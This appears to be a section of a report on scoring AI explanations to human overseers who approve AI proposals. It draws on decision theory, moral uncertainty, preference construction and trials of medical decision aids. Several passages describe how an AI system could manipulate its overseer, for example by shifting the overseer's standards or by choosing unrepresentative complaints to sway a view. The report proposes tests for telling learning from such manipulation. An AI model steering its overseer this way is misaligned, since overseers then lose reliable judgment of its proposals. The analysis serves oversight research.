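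These simple rules are enough because, for an ideal decider, any payoff function on a yes-or-no state is equivalent to a weighted combination of these rules. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another at every kink, it is at least as valuable for every payoff function. A researcher can then recommend it without knowing the overseer's values.

In their paper on the value of information in human-AI decisions, Guo and colleagues used this test to compare five AI models that look for heart problems in chest X-rays. Doctors may disagree about how bad a missed diagnosis is, and may judge it differently for younger and older patients. The researchers measured how much each model's predictions would add to what radiologists had already reported, at kinks spaced 0.01 apart. At every kink, VisionTransformer added the most and Inception v3 the least. A hospital could therefore choose VisionTransformer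 over Inception v3 without settling the disagreement, provided its doctors made good use of the predictions.

Which of two options is better often depends on the payoffs. The strict check passes half of the safe proposals and no harmful ones. If a safe approval gains 10 and a harmful one loses L, following the stronger automated check is worth 7.2 − 0.02L to the overseer, and following the strict check is worth 4. The two are equal when L is 160, which corresponds to a kink of one in 17. To choose between them, the overseer only needs to know whether a harmful approval is more than 16 times as bad as a safe one is good.

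When the payoffs are uncertain, the share of the EVPI that a single explanation recovers is a range. Suppose the overseer knows only that a harmful approval is between 4 and 20 times as bad as a safe one is good. The "clear" or "flagged" explanation then recovers between 40% and 80% of the EVPI for an ideal reader. For the real overseer, who responds to it in the same way whatever the stakes, the range is −12% to 56%. Because this range extends below zero, the explanation could do harm, which can't be seen from the 52% calculated for a single payoff function.

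The researcher has to exclude some payoff functions to get an informative worst case. Guo and colleagues define the worst-case value of a case file as its lowest value over all kinks from 0 to 1. At a kink of 0, rejecting is at least as good as approving whatever the facts, and at a kink of 1 the reverse is true. Even perfect information is worth nothing at these extremes, so the minimum over the whole range is always zero. Deciding which payoff functions are too extreme to consider is itself a judgment about values.

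### What each approach assumes and hides

The calculation with V-shaped rules assumes that whoever uses the explanation knows which payoff function is theirs. It covers a researcher's uncertainty about the overseer's values but not the overseer's own uncertainty about them. An explanation that conveys every fact gets 100% at every kink strictly between 0 and 1, even if the overseer has no idea which kink applies to them. View B drops out because it favors rejection whatever the facts, which makes its EVPI zero and the share undefined.

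The researcher can reveal the loss only by holding the overseer's decisions fixed and scoring them under each view. An overseer who knows the facts but not their own values approves every safe proposal, which yields an average of 8 under view A and −4 under view B. With a probability of 0.7 for view A and 0.3 for view B, the expected value is 4.4. That figure does not show the 30% chance that the explanation leaves the overseer worse off than if they had rejected everything. The range from −4 to 8 shows the possible loss but not its probability.

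The average also depends on probabilities that are hard to check. The facts recover 79% if view A has a 70% chance of being correct and 50% if it has an even chance. We can estimate from past proposals how often they were harmful, but not how often view A was correct. Surveys can help if the overseer resembles the people surveyed, as Chajewska and colleagues assumed their patients did. The average also requires the +10 on view A and the −5 on view B to be on the same scale, which is unnecessary when each view gets its own share.

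Minimax regret is a way to choose an action without probabilities over values. The regret of an action under a given set of values is how much worse it is than the best action, and the rule is to pick the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. For a proposal known to be safe, approving has a regret of 5 if view B is correct, and rejecting has a regret of 10 if view A is correct, so the overseer should approve. Wang and Boutilier choose questions by how quickly the answers reduce the largest regret.

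But the rule ignores evidence about which values are more likely. It recommends approval even when view A has only a 10% chance and approving a safe proposal would therefore lose 3.5 on average. The rule suits an overseer who has no basis for assigning probabilities, but most people have at least some idea of what they care about.

### How questions could raise the share

In the main example, statements about the proposal can recover at most 79% of the value of perfect information. A question that led the overseer to the right view would recover the rest. It would be needed only for safe proposals, since both views reject harmful ones.

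The question is worth asking only if the answer is fairly reliable. Suppose the overseer's answer matches their real values 80% of the time. If they answer "view B", there is still a 37% chance that view A is correct. Approving a safe proposal is worthwhile whenever that chance is above one in three, so the overseer should approve it whichever answer they give, and the question is worth zero. If the answer is right 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 21%, and the overseer should reject the proposal after answering "view B". The question then adds 0.52 per proposal and raises the share from 79% to 88%.

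Chajewska and colleagues could assume that people know their own preferences and that the program only has to learn them. An overseer who is unsure of their own values can't resolve the doubt just by being asked. A useful question would have to bring up something they had not considered, or replace a hard comparison with an easier one. For example, the system could remind the overseer that they rejected a similar proposal last month and ask whether they did so because they were worried about errors or because they wanted a person to read the complaints. A question that only repeats the choice between approving and rejecting probably adds nothing.

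Asking overseers questions can help even when they know exactly what they want, because the explainer may not know what they want. Suppose half of all overseers lose 50 from a harmful approval and the other half lose 500. The system can report either the stronger check or the strict check.

| What the system reports | Average if the loss is 50 | Average if the loss is 500 | Overall average | Share of the EVPI |
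|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the stronger check | 6.2 | 0 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Always the strict check | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Whichever suits the overseer's answer | 6.2 | 4 | 5.1 | 64% |

Asking the overseer one question about how much risk they accept raises the share from 50% to 64%, although the system learns nothing new about any proposal.

Houlding shows that a piece of information never gains value by arriving later in a series of decisions, because fewer choices remain that it could improve. If the overseer's values apply equally to a hundred similar proposals, an accurate answer in the main example is worth 120 before the first proposal and 60 halfway through. A question that takes ten minutes to think through may therefore be worth asking at the start of a project, even if it would take too long for any single approval.

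## Values that are contested, unformed or changed by the explanation

So far, this report has assumed that the overseer has values that good questions could reveal. But overseers may be unsure what they ought to value, and a survey of their preferences can't resolve that. They may also have no settled preference to report, or the explanation may change what they want.

### The value of moral information

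The overseer of the customer complaints may wonder whether people who complain are owed a reply from a person. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the term "moral information" for anything that should change someone's beliefs about a basic moral question, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. They calculate its value in the same way as the value of factual information.

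Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to give away. It could buy bed nets against malaria, which would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life, or fund campaigns for better farming, which would free 380 million hens from cages for about a year each. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that freeing the hens has no moral value, but thinks there is a 1% chance that each hen's year out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The expected value of the campaigns is therefore 1% of 3.8 million healthy human years, or 38,000, so the leader should choose the bed nets.

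If the leader could learn the moral truth first, they would have a 1% chance of switching to the campaigns and gaining 3.7 million years. Perfect moral information is therefore worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through bed nets. With a fixed budget of $10 million, it would be worth spending up to 27% of the money on this information.

Real moral information is less reliable. Suppose the leader consults the philosophical literature and expects the weight of argument to favor the right answer 90% of the time. There is a 10.8% chance that it favors the hens, which would raise the leader's probability from 1% to 8.3%, enough to justify switching. The literature is then worth about 23,000 years, or 63% of the value of perfect moral information. If it is right 75% of the time, it recovers only 8%. At 70%, it recovers nothing, because the leader would not change the decision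 even if the literature favored the hens.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are invented. The calculation also assumes that a healthy human year has the same value whether or not hens matter. Without a link like this between the two moral views, nobody could say how much the leader stands to gain.

### Putting two moral views on one scale

In the two-view example, an explanation that conveys every fact recovers 79% of the EVPI, assuming that the +10 for a safe approval on view A and the −5 on view B are in the same units. If we multiply every payoff on view B by ten, someone certain of view B would make the same choices as before, even between gambles. But a safe approval is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 averaged over the two views, so an overseer who knows all the facts still rejects everything. Learning both the facts and the right view is still worth 5.6,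 because that gain comes entirely from cases where view A is right. The share recovered by the facts falls from 79% to 0, as it does for any multiplier above about 4.7.

Some philosophers conclude that comparing values between moral views is meaningless, since nothing in either view determines how to convert its values into the other's. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons seem obvious. For example, if two views differ only on whether animals matter, saving a human life is presumably worth the same on both.

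Even views with much in common can be compared in more than one way. Suppose that on view A, the time saved by a safe approval is worth 12 and the lost personal contact is worth −2, so a safe approval is worth +10. On view B, personal contact matters 8.5 times as much relative to time. If this is because contact matters more than on view A, the lost contact is worth −17 and a safe approval is worth −5, as before. If it is because time matters less, the time saved is worth only about 1.4 and a safe approval is worth about −0.6. Complete facts recover 79% of the EVPI in the first case and 97% in the second. MacAskill and colleagues regard the two versions in such a pair as different moral views, each of which deserves some probability.

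When the views have no common ground, a researcher can rescale them so that some statistical measure of their payoffs is equal. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every view the same range between its best and worst options. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of the payoffs from their mean. They argue that this best captures the idea of giving each view an equal say.

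The table applies these methods to the two-view example. The first two rows treat a safe approval, a harmful approval and a rejection as the full set of options. The third leaves out harmful approvals.

| Method | Multiplier for view B | Share recovered by the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range, three options | 1.2 | 74% |
| Equal variance, three options | 1.17 | 75% |
| Equal range or variance, safe proposals only | 2 | 57% |

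Here the choice of options matters far more than the choice of statistic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that rescaling separately for each decision can lead to cycles, in which a person should choose one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. They propose rescaling once instead, over all the decisions a person might face, with each weighted by its probability before any evidence came in. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that what someone should do now can't plausibly depend on such prior probabilities, and agrees with Pivato that the weighting is ad hoc.

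Equalizing the variance also rules out the possibility that more is at stake on one view than on another. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man who gradually stops believing that anything matters, first art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. Under equal variance, each loss makes whatever he still values more important, until the last value disappears and nothing matters. They therefore recommend the method only for views that are incomparable.

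Gustafsson argues that it fails even then. Suppose someone considers two moral views equally likely and is about to read an argument that will raise the probability of one of them to 60%. If the argument favors the first view, they will choose between an option worth 5 on that view and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. If it favors the second view, the first option will instead be worth 1 on the first view and 5 on the second. With only two options, equal variance makes the stakes the same on both views, so the person always picks the option that the likelier view ranks higher. Whichever view is correct, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the compromise yields 4. Someone who expects moral information can therefore end up with a plan that is worse on every view they take seriously. According to Gustafsson, any method that avoids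 comparing stakes between views either has this problem or makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, describes their joint search for a neutral formula as a failure in a certain sense.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests taking the scale from the person who has to decide. The overseer would ask how much they would want to approve a safe proposal, supposing that view B were correct. The answers share a scale because they all describe one person's desires. A view with enormous stakes also can't dominate the decision unless the overseer would care that much if it were true. A drawback is that the result reflects the overseer's self-interest as well as their morals, though Makins considers this appropriate in a theory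 of rational choice. The method also requires the overseer's desires to be definite enough to measure.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists have found that many preferences are not that definite. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking about the same options produced different answers. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets:

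- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise losing 5

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% priced the long shot higher. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in 1979. They added incentives and tested 13 possible explanations that would have made it irrelevant to economics, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

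One cause of these reversals seems to be that people give more weight to whatever is in the same units as the answer, so they focus on the size of the prize when asked for a price. When the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of money, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without risk. In another experiment, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

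An overseer's answers could vary in the same way. They might say yes when asked whether to approve a safe proposal, as on view A. But when asked how much money would make up for the lost personal contact, they might name a sum larger than the time saved is worth, as on view B. An explanation that conveys every fact recovers 100% of the EVPI under the first answer. Under the second, the EVPI is zero, so the share is undefined, even though the explanation and the overseer are the same.

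In a 1991 article on value elicitation, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions about what value questions measure. The first is that people have a ready answer to almost any question about their values, and the researcher's task is to avoid distorting it. The second is that people have firm values only on familiar matters and must work out the rest from a few basic commitments. If the second is right, someone who has never thought about automated replies would need time, and probably help, to reach an answer. With too little help, the wording of the question may determine their answer, but too much help may replace their values with the interviewer's.

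People may also form preferences while making a decision. Simon (2008) notes that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them as they decide. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) supports the organizational theorist James March's view that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. It argues that formal analysis can be unhelpful when the decision-maker can't picture what a choice would be like. Trying an option may create a preference for it as well as reveal one.

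A researcher can check for unformed preferences by asking the overseer about the same trade-off in several ways and repeating the questions a few weeks later. If the answers roughly agree, the researcher can use them to set the payoffs. If they conflict, the researcher can show the overseer the conflict and ask which answer they stand by, or report the share of value recovered under each answer. Averaging answers of +10 and −5 would hide the conflict and produce a payoff of +2.5, which isn't the overseer's considered view.

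### When the explanation changes what the overseer wants

Suppose an overseer is certain of view B and rejects every proposal. An AI system's explanation conveys all the facts and also persuades the overseer to adopt view A. The overseer now approves every safe proposal and rejects every harmful one. On view A, the average payoff has risen from 0 to 8, so the explanation recovers 100% of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). On view B, the EVPI is zero and the new decisions lose 4 per proposal.

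If the researcher scores the decisions by the overseer's earlier values (view B), the explainer gains nothing by changing those values. But moral progress then counts as damage. For example, an overseer who read a hundred complaints and realized that most of the writers only wanted a quick refund might be right to care less about personal contact.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a further reason for doubt. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Someone who has not had such an experience may be unable to judge what it would be worth to them. Few explanations of customer complaints affect people in this way, but an overseer deciding whether to allow AI companions in a care home might need to live with one before forming a view.

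Scoring an explanation by the values people hold after hearing it gives credit for moral learning. But it also gives a perfect score to an explainer that talks people into wanting whatever they are about to get. An AI system seeking approval for its proposals could raise its score by changing the overseer's standards, without improving any decision by their original standards.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group and combines their values in a weighted average. If the later values have weight w, a safe approval is worth 10w − 5(1 − w), which is positive when w is above one third. With equal weights, a safe approval is worth 2.5, the new decisions gain 2 per proposal, and the share is again 100%. With a weight of one quarter, it is worth −1.25 and the new decisions lose 1. A small change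 in the weights can therefore turn a perfect score into a loss, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing them. The average also needs a common scale for the different values. An explainer could exploit this by making the overseer feel more strongly about view A, which would increase that view's influence even if its weight stayed the same.

**Idealized values.** The researcher could instead use the values the overseer would have after learning everything relevant and reasoning well. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual situation. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

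The account works well when the missing knowledge is a fact about dehydration. David Sobel argued in 1994 that it fails when the person would have to know what very different lives are like. Some of that knowledge comes only from living the life, and having lived other lives can make it impossible to get. For example, a person who has sampled every alternative can't know what it is like to live in a traditional community without having known any other life. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that someone who had absorbed all this information might be so changed that the original person would have no reason to accept their advice.

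The overseer's choice is much narrower than a choice between whole lives, so an approximation may be good enough. The researcher could let the overseer read real complaints, hear the best case for each view and wait a week before deciding. But if their decision depends on which case they hear first, more information has not identified a single set of values for scoring.

**Gains on both sets of values.** The most cautious method counts only the improvements that the overseer would endorse both before and after the change. The example has none. Suppose instead that the overseer used to approve a quarter of all proposals at random. By no longer approving harmful ones, they gain 0.25 × 0.2 × 50 = 2.5 per proposal on either view. By approving the safe ones they used to reject, they gain 6 on view A and lose 3 on view B. The cautious method counts only the 2.5. Identifying such gains requires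 judging only whether each change is an improvement on each view, so it needs no common scale, although the size of the gains may still differ between views. But the method favors the values the overseer happened to start with, because it can't count any gain that depends on a new moral insight.

### Learning or manipulation

None of these methods distinguishes learning from manipulation. Earlier values, later values and their overlap depend only on what the overseer wanted at two moments. Suppose two overseers adopt the same view, one after reading a hundred representative complaints and the other after reading ten that the AI system picked for being trivial. If they make the same decisions, each of these methods gives them the same score. Idealized values come closest, because a fully informed overseer would know how the system had chosen the complaints. But to use them, a researcher would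 already have to know what that overseer would conclude, which would make the test unnecessary.

Probability theory offers one way to tell whether a change in someone's values came from evidence. An ideal decider can't expect evidence to move them in a known direction, since they would then have reason to move already. If they give view A a probability of 70%, the probabilities they might hold after a moral inquiry must average 70%, as they would with equal chances of 90% and 50%. An explainer that raises the probability to 90% whatever it finds is therefore not supplying evidence. An overseer who starts out certain of view B could not reach view A by Bayes' rule.

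Real people are not ideal, however, and a good argument that few of them have heard may rightly move nearly everyone the same way. A researcher can gather more evidence by having the AI system argue for view A to one randomly chosen group and for view B to another. If both groups move equally far towards the view they heard, the system's persuasive skill probably explains the shift better than the merits of either view. If only one group moves, the argument it heard may be better or just more persuasive.

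Another test is to tell the overseers how their complaints were selected. The second overseer may return to view B after learning how the system picked the ten complaints. The first has less reason to change back after learning that their hundred were typical. People can rationalize a view after the original reason for it has gone, so keeping the view after disclosure is only weak evidence of learning.

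### What trials of medical decision aids measure

Medical researchers face many of these difficulties when they test decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options, explain the likely benefits and harms, and help patients clarify what matters to them. There is often no single right choice, because patients may disagree about whether a small chance of living longer is worth a higher risk of side effects. Many trials therefore measure what patients know separately from whether their choices match their values.

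The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. It compares decision aids with usual care:

| Outcome | Trials | Effect of decision aids (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 107 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) |
| Accurate perception of risks | 25 | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) |
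| Choice matches informed values | 21 | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) |
| Regret about the decision | 22 | No clear difference (−3.05 to 0.59) |

The review rates the evidence on matching as moderate and on the other outcomes as high. Only about a tenth of the trials reported the match.

Converting a ratio of 1.75 into a recovered share requires knowing how many people would make a matching choice without the aid. If 40% would, the aid raises the figure to 70% and prevents half of the mismatches. If only 20% would, it raises the figure to 35% and prevents 19% of them.

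The meaning of a match is also uncertain. In a 2010 review, Karen Sepucha and Elissa Ozanne found that researchers defined and calculated matches in many different ways. One common method, which Theresa Marteau and colleagues proposed in 2001 for prenatal screening, counts a choice as informed if the person knows the main facts and acts in line with their attitude toward the test. A fair objection is that an attitude toward a test is already close to a decision about it. A woman who favors the test and has it counts as matched, even if other things she cares about, such as avoiding a risky follow-up procedure, would have led her to refuse. The result can also depend on where the researcher draws the line between favorable and unfavorable attitudes.

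The result also depends on when patients state their values. If they do so after choosing, they may adjust their values to fit the choice, so the two match even though the decision is no better. If they do so before using the aid, their answers may be poorly formed. If they do so after using the aid but before choosing, the aid may have shaped the values the researcher uses to judge the choice. A biased aid could then score well by moving the values and the choice in the same direction. Measures of regret have a similar weakness, because patients judge the decision by the values they hold afterward.

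Despite these problems, it is useful to keep the measures separate. A quiz can show whether overseers understood the facts without assuming anything about what they should want. The researcher can ask about their values before the explanation, shortly after it and again some weeks later, ideally using neutral questions written by someone other than the explainer. For the overseer who moved from view B to view A, the report would show full marks for knowledge, a share of 100% by the later values, a loss of 4 per proposal by the earlier values, and no gain that holds under both sets of values.
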